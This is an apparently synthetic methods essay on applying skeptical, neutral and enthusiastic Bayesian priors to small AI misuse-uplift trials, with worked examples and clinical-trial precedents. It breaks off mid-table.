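# Skeptical and enthusiastic priors as a sensitivity check for AI uplift estimates

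## Small uplift trials and how a prior changes what they show

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers usually assign participants at random to use either an AI model and the internet or the internet alone, then compare how many in each group succeed. Governments and AI companies use such studies, among other things, to judge whether a chatbot would help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

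Many uplift studies are small, so two readers with different prior expectations can both reason correctly from the same result and reach different conclusions. One remedy from clinical statistics is to analyse a trial with a skeptical, a neutral and an enthusiastic prior, and to report how much the conclusion changes. No published uplift study appears to have done this with these three priors, although the counts needed for the calculation are available in several of them.

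### What an uplift study compares

Uplift here means how much access to an AI model improves performance compared with the internet alone. The word has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards, lists conflicting uses. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has tied the term to help for bad actors, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

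*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as what a non-expert can do with the model beyond what public tools allow. A chatbot's instructions may look alarming, but they give little uplift to someone who could have found the same ones with a search engine. It is hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. One of the 16 practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that patients in the control group of a drug trial probably cannot get the drug, but anyone in an internet-only group might open a chatbot. If the chatbot helps them, the measured uplift will be too small.

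Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use a proxy task. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria and get them to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. The procedure resembles steps that an attacker might need and exposes the volunteers to little danger. Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon, had participants write attack plans, which experts graded.

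The participants are also proxies, because researchers cannot recruit terrorists and instead recruit students and professionals, whose motives and constraints differ. Each task follows only one of many routes, so finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. Statistical intervals do not account for these limitations and therefore make the evidence look firmer than it is.

Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees, the median study had 110 participants and the smallest had fewer than 20. Studies are small partly because they are expensive. According to a post from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The same post ranks the shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than cost.

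Recruitment reduces the sample further. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered and 527 ended up in the study. They were divided among four kinds of weapon and three experimental groups, which left between 35 and 49 people in each combination. The Los Alamos pilot had five people per group. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished the task, compared with one of the five without. After experts gave some guidance and allowed a second attempt, the counts were four and three, so the ratio fell from 3 to 1.3.

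### Three ways to state the effect

An invented trial will serve for the arithmetic. Twenty people attempt a task with AI and twenty attempt it with the internet alone.

| Group | Succeeded | Failed | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 6 | 14 | 20 | 30% |
| Internet only | 3 | 17 | 20 | 15% |

The risk difference is one success rate minus the other, here 15 percentage points. "Risk" is the medical term for the chance of an event, which in an uplift study is success at the task. The risk ratio is one rate divided by the other, here 2.0. The odds ratio is one group's odds (successes divided by failures) divided by the other's. Here that is 6/14 with AI divided by 3/17 without, or 2.43. The two ratios are close when success is rare, so rates of 4% and 2% give a risk ratio of 2.00 and an odds ratio of 2.04.

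How strict a safety threshold looks can depend on which of these scales is used. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, includes an example text in which one trigger for concern is a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points. A model that raised success from 2% to 4% would double the number of novices who succeed but fall far below that threshold.

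For calculation, statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. On the log scale no uplift sits at 0, a doubling and a halving lie equally far from it, and the estimate varies from sample to sample roughly along a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The log odds ratio in the invented trial is 0.887. Its variance is the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts:

1/6 + 1/14 + 1/3 + 1/17 = 0.630

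The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.79. More than half of that variance comes from one cell of the table, the three people who succeeded without AI.

Low success rates make the same relative uplift much harder to detect. A trial needs about 120 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 750 per group to detect a rise from 3% to 6%, which is also a doubling. Planners often learn the true rate too late. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, where far fewer of their 153 novices finished the core tasks than they had assumed.

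Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because a task that everyone can finish leaves no room for uplift. The advice is sound, but it pushes the number of successes in the control group towards zero, where the variance formula no longer works. They expect such studies to be too small for real statistical power, and would rather observe in detail where people go wrong than run a formal test.

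### What "not significant" leaves open

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio in the invented trial runs from 0.51 to 11.5. It includes 1, so the result is not significant by the usual convention. Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.45. A hurried reader might conclude that the AI gave no help.

The same interval includes a tenfold increase in the odds. On the log scale, odds ratios of 1 and 5.9 are equally far from the estimate, so they fit the data equally well. Starting from a 15% success rate, an odds ratio of 5.9 means a rise to 51%. A safety team that read "not significant" as "no uplift" would be ruling out that rise, even though it fits the data as well as no uplift does. If AI truly had a smaller effect, raising success from 15% to 30%, a trial with 20 people per group would reach significance at most one time in five.

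*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* does not allow a non-significant result to be interpreted as no effect unless information about power and precision supports that interpretation. Decision rules do not always make this distinction. Gupta and colleagues record material uplift only if a difference is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and is at least 10% of the measure's range. If the difference for a kind of weapon fails either condition, they record no material uplift, and readers cannot tell from that verdict alone whether the effect was small or the measurement was imprecise.

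### Adding a prior

A decision-maker would like to know how probable it is that uplift exceeds some size. Bayesian analysis can give that probability, which a p-value cannot, but the analyst must first state how probable each effect size was before the trial.

That statement is the prior, a probability distribution for the effect size that doesn't use the study's data. The likelihood describes how well each possible effect size accounts for the observed data, and in the invented trial it is the same for odds ratios of 1 and 5.9. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood at every effect size, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the posterior, the distribution for the effect size given the data. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. People often read an ordinary confidence interval that way, but only a credible interval supports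 that reading. *Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial*, a study of medication errors, mentions this distinction.

If the prior and the likelihood are both normal curves on the log odds ratio scale, the multiplication reduces to a weighted average. The weights are precisions, and precision is one over the variance:

posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + data precision × estimate) ÷ (prior precision + data precision)

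posterior variance = 1 ÷ (prior precision + data precision)

*Bayesian additional evidence for decision making under small sample uncertainty* calls this the normal-normal model and applies it to any estimate that follows a normal curve.

Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.65. It makes help and hindrance equally probable and leaves about a 5% chance of an odds ratio above 2.9. Its precision is 1/0.65², or 2.37, and the precision of the data is 1/0.630, or 1.59. The posterior mean is therefore

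(2.37 × 0 + 1.59 × 0.887) ÷ (2.37 + 1.59) = 0.356

which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.4, down from 2.43. The posterior standard deviation is 0.50, and the 95% credible interval runs from 0.53 to 3.8.

The prior weight, meaning the prior's share of the posterior mean, is 2.37/3.96, or 0.60, so the prior counts for more than all forty participants. *The Bayesian Approach*, a chapter of lecture notes on clinical trials, describes a normal prior as equivalent to the result of an imaginary earlier trial. Here that trial would have had about 60 participants and found no difference between the groups.

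The posterior gives the probabilities the decision-maker wanted. There is a 76% chance of some uplift (an odds ratio above 1) and a 25% chance that AI at least doubled the odds of success. With a flat prior, which leaves everything to the data, those figures would be 87% and 60%. With counts as low as three, the normal curve only approximates the likelihood, so the last digit of each percentage is unreliable.

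### Why one posterior is not enough

The drop from 2.43 to 1.4 depends on the prior's standard deviation, which another analyst could have set differently. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and the same mean of 0, the posterior odds ratio falls to 1.05 (credible interval 0.72 to 1.5), and the chance that AI doubled the odds is below one in a thousand. Almost none of this apparent reassurance comes from the trial, because the prior has a weight of 0.94.

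If the prior is centred on an odds ratio of 2.9, again with a standard deviation of 0.65, the posterior odds ratio is 2.7. The credible interval runs from 1.01 to 7.3, and the chance of some uplift is 98%. A reader who saw only this result would think that a trial of forty people had been enough to establish uplift.

The same thing happens with real data. *Bayesian analysis of a mastitis control plan* tried several priors on a trial of a scheme to reduce udder infections in dairy herds. A skeptical prior reduced the estimated effect to about half, and a very skeptical one reduced it to a fifth. Reporting a single posterior without explaining the prior therefore has much the same problem as reporting only "not significant", because readers cannot tell how much of the conclusion came from the participants' data.

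*The Bayesian Approach* states that there is no accepted correct prior and that priors have great influence in small trials. Clinical researchers usually respond by reporting a set of priors, including one a reasonable skeptic could accept and one a reasonable enthusiast could accept. For an uplift study, this leads to two questions. How much do the conclusions change across reasonable priors? And when do the data contain too little information to overcome those priors, so that people who disagreed before the trial still disagree after it?

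## How skeptical, neutral and enthusiastic priors are built

*Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) shows clinical researchers how to build skeptical and enthusiastic priors. It recommends reporting results under a "community of priors", an idea it credits to *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Kass and Greenhouse, 1989).

Kass and Greenhouse were commenting on a small trial in newborns with respiratory failure that compared conventional care with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In the first stage, all nine babies on ECMO survived, as did six of the ten who had conventional care. Kass and Greenhouse imagined a "cautious reasonable skeptic" who would not have stated a preference for either treatment beforehand. The skeptic did not have to be a real person or share the analysts' views. Many distributions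 fit that description, so they tried 84 priors. Under the two they thought most suitable, the probability that ECMO was the better treatment rose from 50% to about 95%. They also suggested that the skeptic might be "of two minds", with a separate prior for each extreme of opinion.

They chose these priors by judgement. Spiegelhalter and colleagues replaced much of that judgement with a number that trial planners have usually already written down.

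### From the design effect to the priors

Planners choose a sample size that gives the trial a good chance of detecting some particular effect. Call this the design effect, and write it as δ on the log odds ratio scale. The skeptical prior is a normal curve with mean 0 that gives an effect of δ or more a probability of 5%. Since 5% of a normal curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean,

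standard deviation = δ ÷ 1.645

The enthusiastic prior has the same standard deviation as the skeptical prior and a mean of δ. By symmetry, it gives a 5% probability that AI provides no uplift or makes performance worse. "Enthusiastic" here means expecting uplift, whether or not one approves of it, so somebody who fears that chatbots will help attackers holds this prior.

The neutral prior is flat, which is the shape a normal curve approaches as it widens without limit. Spiegelhalter and colleagues call it in some ways the most unrealistic prior, because it treats a relative risk above 10 as being as likely as one below 10. They keep it as a baseline for comparing the others.

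The recipe also fixes how much the skeptical prior counts against the data. In a trial with n observations the estimate has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance that one observation would give. For 90% power at the 5% two-sided level, the planned size must be

n = σ² × (1.960 + 1.282)² ÷ δ²

where 1.960 comes from the significance level and 1.282 from the power. Now write the variance of the prior in the same form, as σ²/n₀, so that n₀ is the size of an imaginary trial carrying the same information. A standard deviation of δ/1.645 means that

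n₀ = σ² × 1.645² ÷ δ²

Dividing one by the other removes both σ and δ:

n₀ ÷ n = (1.645 ÷ 3.242)² = 0.257

The skeptical prior is therefore equivalent to having already seen about a quarter (0.257) of the planned trial and found no difference. Spiegelhalter and colleagues call this a handicap. In a trial that reaches its planned size, the handicap multiplies the usual test statistic by √(1/1.257), or 0.89. The skeptic's 95% credible interval then excludes zero only if the ordinary p-value is about 0.028 or lower, instead of 0.05.

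With 80% power, the same calculation gives (1.645 ÷ 2.802)², or 0.345. Lawrence Joseph and Stanley Shapiro made this point in the published discussion of the paper and worried that a handicap of a quarter or a third might penalise people who had planned their trials well.

### A set of priors for uplift studies

The reanalyses of uplift studies in later sections all use the same priors. These start from the success rates assumed in planning Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices, which were 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI. The odds are 0.188/0.812 = 0.232 and 0.404/0.596 = 0.678, so the odds ratio is 2.93 and its logarithm is 1.074. Dividing this logarithm by 1.645 gives a standard deviation of 0.653. The risk ratio is 0.404/0.188 = 2.15 and its logarithm is 0.765, so the same division gives a standard deviation of 0.465.

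| Prior | Log odds ratio: mean (SD) | 95% range, odds ratio | Log risk ratio: mean (SD) | 95% range, risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0 (0.653) | 0.28 to 3.6 | 0 (0.465) | 0.40 to 2.5 |
| Neutral | flat | unlimited | flat | unlimited |
| Enthusiastic | 1.074 (0.653) | 0.81 to 10.5 | 0.765 (0.465) | 0.86 to 5.3 |

This skeptic is fairly open-minded. The prior gives a 14% chance that AI at least doubles the odds of success, and the same chance that it at least halves them. When success is rare, the skeptical prior on the odds ratio scale carries about as much information as a study with nine successes, split evenly between the groups. (For rare events the variance of a log odds ratio is roughly 4 divided by the number of events, and 4/0.653² is 9.4.)

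The analyst has to choose between the odds ratio and risk ratio scales before seeing the results, because they do not give equivalent priors. When success is rare, a study's odds ratio and risk ratio are nearly equal, and so are their standard errors. But the skeptical prior is twice as precise on the risk ratio scale (1/0.465² is 4.6, against 2.3), so it pulls the estimate harder towards no effect. This is because both priors start from a success rate of 18.8%, where the two ratios differ substantially. The risk ratio also has an upper limit, since a success rate of 18.8% cannot rise more than 5.3-fold, and the enthusiastic prior puts between 2% and 3% of its probability above that limit. The odds ratio has no upper limit, which is a reason to prefer it.

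### When the design effect is unrealistic

Spiegelhalter and colleagues warn that the recipe makes sense only if the design effect is realistic. If planners assume far too large an effect, the prior's standard deviation grows with it and the prior is no longer skeptical. They note that this happens because a larger assumed effect reduces the sample size a trial needs. In the discussion of the paper, Frank Dunstan strongly suspected that planners often choose the effect simply to get satisfactory power at a convenient sample size.

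This problem especially affects small uplift studies, because a smaller study would produce a wider skeptical prior. The invented trial in the previous section, with 20 people per group, would have 80% power only for a rise from 15% to about 56%, an odds ratio of about 7. A skeptical prior built from that odds ratio has a standard deviation of 1.2 and gives a 28% chance that AI at least doubles the odds, twice the chance under the skeptical prior in the set above. Applying one set of priors to every study prevents this, but the results then rely heavily on one pair of design rates.

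### What size of uplift matters

Someone has to decide how large an uplift must be to matter. In clinical trials, this decision depends on a treatment's side effects, inconvenience and price. Spiegelhalter and colleagues use a "range of equivalence" with two limits. The new treatment is clearly worth having if its effect is above the upper limit, and the old one is preferable if the effect is below the lower limit. Someone who knew that the true effect lay between the limits could not make a definite choice. In a trial of a drug combination for bowel cancer, the range ran from no reduction in the death rate to a 25% reduction. A smaller benefit would not have justified the toxicity and expense.

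For an uplift study, the upper limit becomes a materiality threshold, the smallest uplift that would change a safety decision. Below it, AI may give real help, but not enough to make a company add a safeguard or delay a release. The lower limit matters less than it does to a clinician, who has two treatments to choose between. A safety team that found AI hindering novices would do much the same as one that found no effect. In the discussion, Joseph Kadane questioned whether even a clinical trial always needed three regions. Two are usually enough for a decision on whether to restrict a model.

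The threshold and the design effect are different quantities that are easy to confuse. Statisticians have variously defined the design effect as the smallest worthwhile difference, as a difference worth detecting and as a difference that is likely to occur. Spiegelhalter and colleagues observe that clinicians' expectations of a treatment often lie close to their demands of it, which hides the distinction. In an uplift study the two can be far apart. A safety team might care about a 50% increase in the odds of success even if the researchers could only afford to look for a threefold one. Before any data, the two priors give these probabilities that uplift reaches various thresholds:

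| Threshold (odds ratio) | Success rate, from 18.8% | Skeptical | Enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 50% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 25.8% | 27% | 85% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 14% | 72% |
| 2.93 | 40.4% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 53.7% | 0.7% | 21% |

A threshold in percentage points must first be converted to an odds ratio, and the result depends on the share of novices who succeed without AI. The 30-point threshold in McCaslin and colleagues' example text corresponds to an odds ratio of 4.1 if that share is 18.8%, and 23 if it is 2%.

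Spiegelhalter and colleagues think it reasonable for the range of equivalence to change during a trial. Sheila Gore was more wary and wanted reference limits that people could appeal to if a treatment's supporters tried to change the criteria in its favor. Her caution applies well to AI developers, since the company that sets the threshold often wants to release the model.

### Which prior a result has to overcome

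A reader given three posteriors still needs to know which one to look at. For decisions about stopping a trial early, Spiegelhalter and colleagues propose examining the posterior from the skeptical prior if the data show an effect, and the posterior from the enthusiastic prior if they show little or no effect. The chosen prior represents "an adversary who will need to be disillusioned by the data". A result that changes the mind of someone who holds that prior should also persuade people with milder views.

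Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied the rule to the bowel cancer trial, where an analysis of 192 deaths put the death rate in the control group at about 1.5 times the rate with the drug combination. Under a flat prior, the treatment had a 78% chance of meeting the clinical threshold. The design effect was a ratio of 1.35, so the skeptical prior carried the weight of 120 deaths with no difference between the groups. With that prior, the estimated ratio fell to 1.28. The chance that the treatment was no better than the control was 1.5%, but the chance that it met the threshold fell to 35%. A skeptic would have accepted that the treatment worked but not that it worked well enough, and Spiegelhalter's group thought the trial might have continued.

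Their example of a null result is a trial of misonidazole, a drug that doctors hoped would strengthen radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. After 108 events the results slightly favoured the control group, and the drug was also causing nerve damage. Under the enthusiastic prior the posterior mean still slightly favoured the drug, but the chance of a benefit large enough to justify the nerve damage was only 1.6%. Somebody who had expected the drug to work could therefore have agreed to stop the trial, as the Medical Research Council did at the time without a Bayesian analysis.

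The misonidazole trial also shows why the rule needs a threshold. No realistic amount of data would make an enthusiast certain that the effect was exactly zero or negative, but data can make a large effect improbable, which is enough for a practical decision.

### When the effect is a harm

In a drug trial, a skeptical prior protects patients from treatments that do not work, so Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend it to regulators, whom they describe as a public watchdog. In a study of misuse uplift, however, a large effect is the danger, so a prior centred on no uplift is the reassuring one. A company that tested a null result only against that prior would be persuading people who already thought large uplift improbable. To support a claim of safety, the result has to convince people who start from the enthusiastic prior.

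Suppose that three of 20 people succeed with AI and three of 20 succeed without it. The estimated log odds ratio is 0, with variance 2 × (1/3 + 1/17) = 0.784. The precision of the data is 1.28, against 2.35 for either normal prior. Under the skeptical prior, the chance that AI at least doubles the odds falls from 14% to 9%, and under the neutral prior it is 22%. The enthusiastic posterior has a mean of

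(2.35 × 1.074) ÷ (2.35 + 1.28) = 0.70

which is an odds ratio of 2.0. The chance of at least a doubling falls from 72% only to 50%. A perfectly null result from forty people would leave somebody who began with serious concerns about the model unable to call it safe or dangerous. With equal success rates of 15%, a trial would need about 150 people per group to bring that chance down to 5%.

Null results should be tested against the enthusiastic prior in both clinical trials and misuse studies, but this matters more in misuse studies because mistaken reassurance is the worse error there. How to treat a positive result is less obvious. Peter Armitage argued in the discussion that regulators should take toxic effects at face value and not minimise them because other drugs had not shown them. Spiegelhalter and colleagues replied that some skepticism about surprising data is reasonable even when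 the surprise is a harm. They also said that their scheme would stop a trial more readily for harm than for benefit, because a treatment has to clear a positive threshold before it counts as superior.

Both positions have a place in uplift studies. A researcher who wants to publish the claim that a model gives material uplift should be able to convince a skeptic, but a safety team deciding whether to add a precaution doesn't need to wait until a skeptic would be convinced. If it did, a small study could almost never trigger the precaution, however alarming its estimate.

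Commercial incentives also differ between drug trials and AI uplift studies. Susan Ellenberg, then at the US Food and Drug Administration, pointed out that a drug company gains from an enthusiastic prior because it makes a high posterior probability of benefit easier to reach. An AI company that wants to release a model gains from a skeptical prior instead. Jay Herson, a statistical consultant, expected drug companies to resist a community of priors for fear that regulators would pick the least favourable, which for an AI developer would be the enthusiastic one.

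### Heavy tails and exact zeros

When the data contradict a normal prior, the estimate moves away from the prior slowly. Cook, Fúquene and Pericchi Guerra (2011), in *Skeptical and Optimistic Robust Priors for Clinical Trials*, illustrate this with a drug trial in which 26 of 97 patients died on the conventional treatment and 13 of 193 on the new one. The odds of death were about 80% lower on the new treatment. Their normal skeptical prior gave a 2.5% chance that the new treatment reduced the odds by half or more, and it carried slightly more information than the trial itself. The posterior estimate was a reduction of only 54%, with a 62% chance that the true reduction was at least half.

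They then replaced the normal curve with a Cauchy distribution, which has a similar shape but much heavier tails, and kept the centre and the 2.5% tail the same. The posterior estimate was now a 78% reduction, with a 95% chance of a reduction of at least half. With a normal prior, the posterior mean is always the same fraction of the estimate from the data, however extreme that estimate is, but with a Cauchy prior the gap between them shrinks towards zero as the estimate moves further from the prior's centre. Cook and colleagues conclude that skeptics and enthusiasts with heavy-tailed priors will agree sooner if the data contradict one of them.

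The scale of a Cauchy skeptical prior comes from the design effect and the chosen tail probability. For a 5% tail it is

scale = δ ÷ tan(0.45π) = 1.074 ÷ 6.31 = 0.17

The skeptical Cauchy prior then puts half its probability on odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.19, while the skeptical normal prior puts half between 0.64 and 1.55. The Cauchy prior therefore gives more probability to tiny effects, but it also gives a 2.3% chance to at least a tenfold increase in the odds, about a hundred times the chance under the normal prior.

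That combination does little for small studies. In the first invented trial, where six of 20 succeeded with AI and three of 20 without it, numerical integration with the Cauchy prior gives a 65% chance of some uplift and a 9% chance that AI doubled the odds. The normal skeptical prior gave 76% and 25%. Heavy tails help only when the estimate lies many standard errors from the centre of the prior. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a check for such conflict that compares the estimate with the prior's prediction, allowing for the uncertainty of both. In the trial that Cook and colleagues used, the normal skeptical prior gave less than one chance in a thousand of a result so favourable to the drug. In the invented trial the corresponding chance is 19%, so the data hardly conflict with the prior. Heavy-tailed priors are a useful extra check for a study with a surprising and fairly precise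 result, but for most uplift studies they would make the skeptic harder to convince.

Another alternative puts a lump of probability on an effect of exactly zero and spreads the rest over other values. The data change the lump's probability according to how well an effect of zero predicts the result compared with the rest of the prior. For example, an analyst might give exactly zero uplift a 50% probability and spread the other half along the normal skeptical prior. In the invented trial, the observed log odds ratio of 0.887 has a density of 0.269 if the effect is zero and 0.267 under the other half of the prior, so the probability of exactly zero uplift remains at 50%. The probability of any uplift is then only about 38%, even though twice as many people in the trial succeeded with AI as without it.

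Kass and Greenhouse doubted that lump priors suit many clinical trials. Two treatments will usually differ at least a little, so the useful questions are which is better and by how much. They also found the method very sensitive to how the rest of the prior is spread. With one very wide prior on the effect, the data from the baby trial gave a 96% chance that ECMO was better. When a lump at zero was added to that prior, the same data favoured no difference by about two to one. An effect of exactly zero is also hard to believe in uplift studies, because access to a chatbot changes how people spend their time on a task. A materiality threshold already separates negligible uplift from uplift that matters, without assuming that the effect could be exactly zero.

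### Whether the priors are arbitrary

Ellenberg found the handicap no less arbitrary than conventional hypothesis tests, and expected regulators and companies to argue at length over its size. Spiegelhalter and colleagues agreed that the choice is arbitrary, in the same way as 5% significance and 80% or 90% power. That is a fair reply to someone who accepts those conventions, but it isn't a reason to choose 5% as the skeptic's tail. Cook and colleagues used 2.5%. In the first invented trial, changing to 2.5% would lower the skeptic's chance of a doubling from 25% to 18%. The enthusiast's chance, with the original 5% tail, is 73%. The exact tail matters much less than the choice between skeptic and enthusiast, and a reader who sees both results can allow for that choice.

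Gelman raises a more serious objection in *Specifying a prior distribution for a clinical trial*. A power calculation needs only a reasonable working assumption, because the analysis will not depend on it, but a prior is part of the analysis. He would rather base the prior on similar experiments. Failing that, he would use a "weakly informative" prior, which discourages absurd values but is wide enough that the data mostly determine the conclusion. For a log odds ratio, he suggests a Cauchy distribution centred at 0 with a scale of 2.5. This gives a 26% probability to an odds ratio above 10, so in an uplift study it would act much like the neutral prior.

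Gelman is right that a design effect is weak evidence about the true effect. His objection would be decisive if the skeptical or the enthusiastic posterior were offered as the answer, but it matters less when the two priors are used to show how much the answer can change. For published studies, the design effect also has a practical advantage, because the planners wrote it down before they had any results. Stuart Pocock noted in the 1994 discussion that creating a prior after the data arrive might count as cheating, and anyone reanalysing an uplift study today has to do that. Using a fixed formula and a design effect from the planning stage gives the analyst less room to adjust the prior until the conclusion looks right.

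Andrew Grieve, who opened that discussion, proposed replacing the "artificial constructs" with the beliefs of the most skeptical and most enthusiastic real clinicians. Spiegelhalter and colleagues preferred the constructed priors, partly because the enthusiastic one was usually close to what participating clinicians believed.

An analyst can also calculate how strong a prior would have to be to overturn the result. Bradley Carlin described work of this kind in the discussion. In the bowel cancer trial, the estimate lay 2.77 standard errors from zero. To leave at least a 2.5% probability that the treatment was no better than the control, a skeptical prior would have to be equivalent to about 192 deaths with no difference between the groups, as many deaths as the trial recorded. Readers can judge whether anyone has grounds for that much skepticism without accepting a particular tail probability.

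Centring the skeptical prior on zero is harder to defend for AI than for medicine. Spiegelhalter and colleagues justify it by the record of clinical research, in which many new treatments, perhaps most, turn out to be ineffective. They concede that such caution would be less attractive in a field where new treatments usually worked. Uplift research has no record of comparable length, so for now the skeptical prior is one a reasonable person could hold, but it lacks the support that a long record of failed treatments gives it in medicine.

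## What these priors have done in clinical trials

Trial teams have sometimes written down these priors before the results came in, and statisticians have applied them afterwards to trials whose results were hard to interpret.

### Priors written before the results

The UK's Medical Research Council ran a trial comparing high-energy neutron therapy with conventional radiotherapy for pelvic cancers. In March 1988, before any results were disclosed, interviewers questioned ten clinicians and physicists who knew the treatment. On average, they wanted one-year survival to rise from 50% to 61.5% before they would recommend neutrons for routine use. They gave neutrons a 26% chance of doing that well and a 28% chance of being worse than conventional treatment.

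Spiegelhalter and colleagues turned these answers into a normal prior for the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which is one group's death rate divided by the other's. Here the conventional group's rate is on top, so a ratio above 1 favours neutrons. The prior had a mean of 0.169 and carried as much information as 48 deaths. By January 1990 the trial had 151 patients and 59 deaths, and the hazard ratio was 0.66, against neutrons. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.40 to 1.10, included no difference. Weighting each mean by its number of deaths gives

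posterior mean = (48 × 0.169 − 59 × 0.416) ÷ (48 + 59) = −0.154

posterior standard deviation = 2 ÷ √107 = 0.193

The clinicians' threshold corresponds to a hazard ratio of 1.43, or 0.355 on the log scale, which is 2.6 standard deviations above the posterior mean. Even with this hopeful prior, the chance of a worthwhile benefit was only 0.4%. The principal investigator had decided to suspend recruitment and the monitoring committee ratified that decision, which the Bayesian analysis supports but did not cause.

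Earlier randomised trials of neutrons, which used different doses, provided another prior. It carried as much information as a trial with 138 deaths and put the hazard ratio at 0.57, close to what the new trial found. The experts had expected a ratio of about 1.18.

Two later trials of CHART, a schedule that delivers radiotherapy three times a day for twelve consecutive days, used priors in their monitoring. For the trial in head and neck cancer, nine participating clinicians each distributed 100% probability over possible changes in two-year disease-free survival. One put 40% on CHART making survival worse and nothing on a gain of more than 10 percentage points. Another put all 100% on a gain of at least 10 points, so the two opinions did not overlap.

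Spiegelhalter and colleagues averaged the nine distributions to represent a typical participating clinician. The averaged distribution had a median gain of 11 points and an 8% chance of harm. But clinicians who agree to enter patients in a trial may not be typical of their profession. *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas into Health-Care Evaluation* (Spiegelhalter, 2004) reports that oncologists who declined to take part in the CHART trials were considerably more skeptical. The team therefore also used a skeptical prior derived from the design effect.

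In the lung cancer trial, the monitoring committee looked at the results each year. The hazard ratios below are the death rate with CHART divided by the death rate with standard treatment, so a lower ratio favors CHART. A ratio of 0.80 corresponds to a gain of about 7 percentage points in two-year survival.

| Year | Deaths | Hazard ratio, data alone | Hazard ratio, skeptical prior | Skeptic's chance of a ratio below 0.80 |
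|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 78 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 56% |
| 1993 | 192 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 73% |
| 1994 | 275 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 60% |
| 1995 | 379 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 48% |
| 1996 | 444 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 52% |

The early estimates of benefit shrank as the trial went on, while those made with the skeptical prior changed much less. In 1993 the p-value was 0.001, but the committee recommended continuing. Spiegelhalter thinks a conventional stopping rule might have ended the trial then, with an exaggerated estimate of the benefit. This is one trial, described by a statistician who helped devise the method, but it shows how a skeptical prior can moderate extreme early results.

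Fayers, Ashby and Parmar (1997), in *Bayesian Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, warn that a trial that stops early with a striking result may leave skeptical clinicians unconvinced and so fail to change how they treat patients. They therefore suggest that the prior should represent the skepticism of the people whose practice the trial is meant to influence.

Spiegelhalter concludes that the final lung results should persuade even a skeptic to adopt CHART, but the table only partly supports this. The skeptic would be almost certain of some benefit but would put the chance that it reached 7 points at 52%. Clinicians had originally asked for 13.5 points, and the investigators reasonably lowered the requirement to 7 after CHART proved less toxic and inconvenient than expected. The skeptic would not have been convinced under the original requirement.

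CHART's final hazard ratio in head and neck cancer was 0.95, so the investigators tested the result against the clinicians' enthusiastic prior. That prior gave about a 69% chance that CHART would improve disease-free survival by at least 7 percentage points. The data reduced this to 8%, so even clinicians who started out enthusiastic should doubt that the benefit is that large.

The clinicians had expected the hazard to fall by about a quarter in both cancers. The result for lung cancer matched that expectation, but the result for head and neck cancer did not. With the neutron trial included, expert expectations have a mixed record.

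### Two trials that narrowly missed significance

The EOLIA trial tested ECMO, a form of artificial lung support, in adults with very severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, a type of lung failure. Doctors randomly assigned 124 patients to early ECMO and 125 to conventional ventilation, with ECMO available as a rescue treatment. After 60 days, 35% of the ECMO group and 46% of the control group had died (p = 0.09). The trial had stopped early for futility. One editorial concluded that routine ECMO was no better than keeping it as a rescue, while another concluded that ECMO probably had some benefit.

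Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome and Posterior Probability*, reanalysed the result under a range of priors. The trial's planners had hoped to reduce mortality from 60% to 40%, a risk ratio of 0.67. The "skeptical" and "strongly enthusiastic" priors in the table use that ratio as the design effect. The other two named priors use a risk ratio of 0.78, the effect found in an earlier trial of gentler ventilation. The last row uses a prior based on three previous ECMO studies.

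| Prior | Equivalent earlier trial | Posterior risk ratio (95% credible interval) | Any benefit | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio below 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly skeptical | 264 patients, no effect | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.09) | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| Skeptical | 100 patients, no effect | 0.84 (0.64 to 1.07) | 93% | 39% | 5% |
| Neutral | none | 0.78 (0.56 to 1.04) | 96% | 60% | 18% |
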